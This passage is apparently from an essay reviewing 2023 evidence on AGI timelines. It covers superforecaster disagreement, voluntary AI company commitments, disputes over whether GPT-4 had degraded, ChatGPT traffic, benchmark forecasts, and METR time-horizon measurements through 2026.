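| Number who answered | 32 to 34 | 23 to 24 | 9 |
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that months of argument barely narrowed the participants' disagreements, which were largest about the risks from AI. On the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers fell by 38% over the tournament, while that of the nine AI experts' answers rose by 35%.

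Taken at face value, the report could have moved a forecaster's AGI date back by years. Consider a forecaster who in July 2023 agreed with Metaculus's general AI median of October 2031, assumed the same chance of AGI in every month, and then gave the superforecasters a quarter of the weight. The superforecasters saw about a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2035, so the combined median would be around the start of 2036, about four years later than before. This probably understates the shift, because the superforecasters' question was easier to satisfy than the general AI question.

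The forecasts in the July report dated from October 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4. Metaculus's own date for general AI had since shifted earlier by about nine years, and the superforecasters might have changed their minds too. Hadshar wrote that what to conclude depended on a reader's existing views and on which group the reader expected to be most accurate. A moderate shift to a later date was reasonable for someone who had never considered the superforecasters' view, but a four-year shift was too much for forecasts that old.

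The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the forecasts against three benchmarks, including MMLU, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters had given 2.3%. Across all the questions that had resolved, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. On benchmarks, the superforecasters made a larger version of the mistake Prieto found on Metaculus.

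### Voluntary rules

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven leading AI companies. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

- test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, partly with outside experts
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
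- protect unreleased weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to show that images and audio come from AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" for problems such as cancer and climate change

None of these commitments limits how large a model a company may train or how soon it may start, and the last one supports further development. The testing commitment applies to major public releases, but it sets no minimum testing period and has no rule about what happens if a model does badly. The commitments that concern particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Llama 2, released three days earlier, was too weak to be covered.

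A system counts on Metaculus only once the public can learn of it, so a few months of testing could make the AGI date a few months later. Meta had already held back a mid-sized version of Llama 2 because it lacked time to test it properly. But it released the larger, more capable version, so the delay did not slow the best models.

Eight more companies made similar commitments on 12 September, among them IBM, Adobe and Nvidia. Nvidia made most of the chips used to train AI, but the commitments did not restrict their sale. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them a "bridge to government action" and says that an executive order was being prepared. In July the administration had acknowledged that managing the risks would require new laws. Until those laws passed, the administration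 depended on what companies would accept, and a company had little reason to accept a cap or a delay that its rivals might refuse.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded on 26 July, asked even less of its members. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the Forum would support safety research, identify best practices, build a public library of tests and share information with governments. Members had to show a "strong commitment" to safety and to develop and deploy frontier models, which the Forum defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this definition would exclude a company that stopped trying to beat the best model.

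Both announcements may still have made binding rules more likely. Amodei had named government restrictions, or a decision by companies to slow down for safety, as the main thing that could make the two-or-three-year forecast wrong. But companies that help to write the rules may get weaker ones. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". If a forecaster decided that, on balance, rules which delay AGI by two years had become five percentage points more likely, the expected date would move back by 0.05 × 24 months, or about five weeks, which is far too little to detect in the general AI median.

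## Whether AI progress had slowed after GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many people said that AI had stalled, but they meant different things. Some meant that no company had released a model better than GPT-4, and others that GPT-4 itself was getting worse. Newspapers reported that fewer people were visiting ChatGPT. Some thought that larger models would bring smaller gains. The Metaculus criteria for AGI don't include website visits, but an end to the gains from larger models could delay AGI by decades.

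### GPT-4 without a rival

Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, while Claude 2 beat it on some tests, such as Python exercises, but did worse on others, such as school mathematics. GPT-4 kept its overall lead all year. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December but did not release it until February 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus slightly exceeded GPT-4's published MMLU score on 4 March 2024. So the claim was true for 2023, not counting OpenAI's own updates to GPT-4.

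The lack of a successor to GPT-4 by the end of September 2023 was weak evidence about whether progress had slowed. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 1,020 days later. By 30 September 2023, GPT-4 had been out for 200 days, about a fifth of that gap. At the same pace, a successor would have arrived at the end of December 2025. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, after 877 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so anyone who believed him learned nothing from its absence in September.

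A single gap between two models is a weak basis for estimating a rate, and another laboratory could have overtaken GPT-4 sooner. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, listed six language models from various laboratories that had set broad new records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in t years is e^(−1.7t). That is 18% for a year and 39% for 200 days, so a wait like the one up to September was quite likely even if progress had not slowed.

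### Whether GPT-4 got worse

Complaints about GPT-4 spread on Twitter and Reddit from late spring. DailyAI quoted Peter Yang, a product lead at the games company Roblox, who thought GPT-4's writing had declined, and others who found the model "lazy" and "forgetful". OpenAI denied making it worse. One popular explanation was that heavier users noticed more of its faults.

In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm complaints that GPT-4 had got worse. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI still offered to developers. The first draft tested them on four tasks: deciding whether a number is prime, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. Gizmodo reported that GPT-4's accuracy on the prime number task fell from nearly 100% to 2.4%. The blog post *GPT-4 Isn't 95.2%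 Worse Now* took its title from the size of that drop in percentage points.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", without either really checking. The March version would list the possible divisors and then conclude that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

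The coding result had a similar weakness. The June version tended to put ordinary text around its code, so the output did not run without editing, and the test did not measure whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues later revised the study, adding four tasks and mixing 500 composites with the 500 primes. On the revised test, GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The two teams used different composites, which may explain why GPT-4 scored 84% when Narayanan and Kapoor had judged all the models equally bad. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, which removes about 95% of the composites in the range. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Labeling those numbers composite and all the rest prime would also have scored about 84%.

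The revised study found better evidence of a real change when it tested GPT-4 on counting "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Asked to reason step by step and count the happy numbers in a short interval, GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June. The March version wrote about 2,160 characters per answer, and the June version wrote ten. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version was right 27.0% of the time and the June version 32.0%. The June version had apparently stopped following the instruction to show its work, and its arithmetic was no worse.

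This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. A model gets its abilities from pretraining, which takes months and which a company does not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which of those abilities appear in response to a prompt. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

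Users still had a fair complaint, since a prompt that worked in March could fail in June. But the study gave no evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability, and an AGI forecaster could ignore the study. Both Metaculus questions are about the first system to pass, so a worse update in June would not cancel an ability that a company had already demonstrated in March.

### Visits to ChatGPT

On 7 July the Washington Post reported that ChatGPT had lost users for the first time, "shaking faith in AI revolution". The figures came from the web traffic company Similarweb, which estimated that visits to the ChatGPT site fell 9.7% from May to June. It estimated further falls of nearly 10% in July and 3.2% in August, to 1.43 billion, for a total drop of about a fifth in three months.

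The usual reply was that visits had fallen because students were on holiday. If so, visits should have recovered when term started, which would not be expected if the novelty had worn off. Similarweb found that the share of younger visitors had dropped over the summer and began to recover in August, when many American schools reopened, and total visits rose again in September. The visit count also left out people who had switched to the ChatGPT phone app, which OpenAI launched in May, and those who used GPT-4 through other companies' products.

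The fall was real but mostly seasonal. Even a lasting fall would have affected AGI's arrival date only indirectly, by making investors less willing to pay for larger models.

### Smaller gains from larger models

The idea that larger models would soon bring smaller gains predated GPT-4. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post wondered whether "we've already eaten the easy scaling gains". At MIT in April 2023, Altman said that the age of ever larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. Raza Habib of the software company Humanloop, who met Altman the next month, reported that Altman had meant only that OpenAI could not keep multiplying the size of its models as fast as before, and that larger models would still be better.

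In August the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in a newsletter essay whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. He based his case on reliability and money more than on test scores, arguing that the models made things up, that nobody had a principled way to stop this, and that revenue was small relative to the companies' valuations. These are serious concerns for an investor, but they matter less to a forecast of when a machine will pass four specified tests, though a system that makes things up would struggle with a hostile judge.

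Test scores showed no sign of a plateau. In 2021 Steinhardt paid forecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting company, to predict the best results on MMLU and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. In 2022 Steinhardt added a personal forecast and compared it with Metaculus's. Steinhardt (2023) scored all of these forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% | 57% |
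| Actual, June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's forecast for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus's forecast for June 2023 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Actual, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

In 2022, progress was much faster than forecasters predicted. The results for 2023 were more mixed. Hypermind was again much too low on MMLU, but Steinhardt and Metaculus guessed slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, and both results were well within their ranges. This is consistent with good forecasts and progress about as fast as these forecasters expected, and they had expected it to be fast.

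GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and Steinhardt credited most of that gain to scale. A version of GPT-4 with extra training set the MATH record, in a paper published eleven weeks after GPT-4's release. Steinhardt guessed that about 8 of the 18 points gained came from teaching the model to write out its solutions step by step. In August another team reported 84.3% on MATH by letting GPT-4 run code. Commenters disagreed about whether that should count, because the human contestants had no calculators. Even without that result, people were still improving GPT-4's performance while it had no successor.

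The review also reports Metaculus's median forecasts for June 2024. On 2 August 2023 they were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU, up from 83% and 88% a year earlier. The forecasters did not expect benchmark progress to stop, since the MATH figure implied a gain of 19 points in a year.

### How far a pause should move an AGI date

If AI progress pauses for six months and then resumes at its old pace, the pause should push an AGI forecast back by at most six months, and by less if the forecast already allowed for some lulls. A larger revision makes sense only if the pause suggests that progress has slowed for good.

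Steinhardt's rate gives a rough idea of how strongly it suggested that. Suppose that in a lasting slowdown record-setting models arrive half as often. The chance of 200 days without one is then 63%, compared with 39% at the normal pace, so the silence up to September 2023 was 1.6 times as likely in a slowdown. Suppose too that a slowdown halves the monthly chance of AGI. If h is the normal monthly chance and p the probability of a slowdown, the median is T months away, where

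(1 − p)e^(−hT) + pe^(−hT/2) = ½.

For a forecaster whose median was eight years away, the silence should have had these effects:

| Chance of a lasting slowdown, before | After 200 days | Median moves later by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | under 2 months |
| 20% | 28% | 5 to 6 months |
| 50% | 61% | about 8 months |

A forecaster who had never taken a slowdown seriously had little reason to start 200 days after GPT-4's release. Someone already certain of a slowdown would not have changed their forecast either, because it already assumed the slow pace. None of these changes reaches a year, roughly the size needed to stand out from the general AI question's ordinary movements. For a forecaster who began with a 20% chance of a slowdown, the lull would have had to last just over a year to move the forecast that much. Claude 3 Opus arrived 356 days after GPT-4. Different assumptions would shift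 these numbers, but it is hard to find reasonable ones that make the summer of 2023 decisive.

AGI forecasts can depend more on how progress compares with the forecaster's expectations than on the pace itself. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that one measure of AI ability had grown about 50% faster in 2025 than historically. The post still treated the year as a reason to revise AGI timelines, because ryan_greenblatt had thought a much bigger acceleration was plausible and it had not happened.

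### What later measurement shows

That measure was the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time skilled people need to complete it. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them much faster than people do. The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

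| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
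| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

Between March and November 2023, OpenAI's best model hardly improved on these tasks. The long-run trend from 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, would have taken the horizon to about eight minutes by November. People who sensed a lull that summer seem to have been right, at least about OpenAI, but the numbers are uncertain. METR's earlier set of tasks showed a clear improvement between the same two versions of GPT-4, from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time barely changed.

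The horizon then grew about ninetyfold in two years, though the early growth was easier than it looks. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the models later passed 5 hours as well.

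Claims of a slowdown returned in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and Ilya Sutskever, by then running another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. But in September OpenAI had already released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), using an index that combines many benchmarks, dates a doubling in the speed of progress to mid-to-late 2024, after a roughly constant pace. Progress often comes in steps, so a steady long-run pace is compatible with a flat 2023.

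By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress has been slower on work that is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can train on the results.

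The best evidence for smaller gains from larger models comes from OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of its code before any fine-tuning. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times faster after that. Pretraining may therefore have been improving slowly when Altman and Marcus spoke, but the chart plots the error against release date, not size, so it doesn't show how much each increase in size helped. The claim failed as a forecast that AI itself would level off. During those years, companies found other ways to improve their models, much as Altman had said they would, and the time horizon went from minutes to hours.
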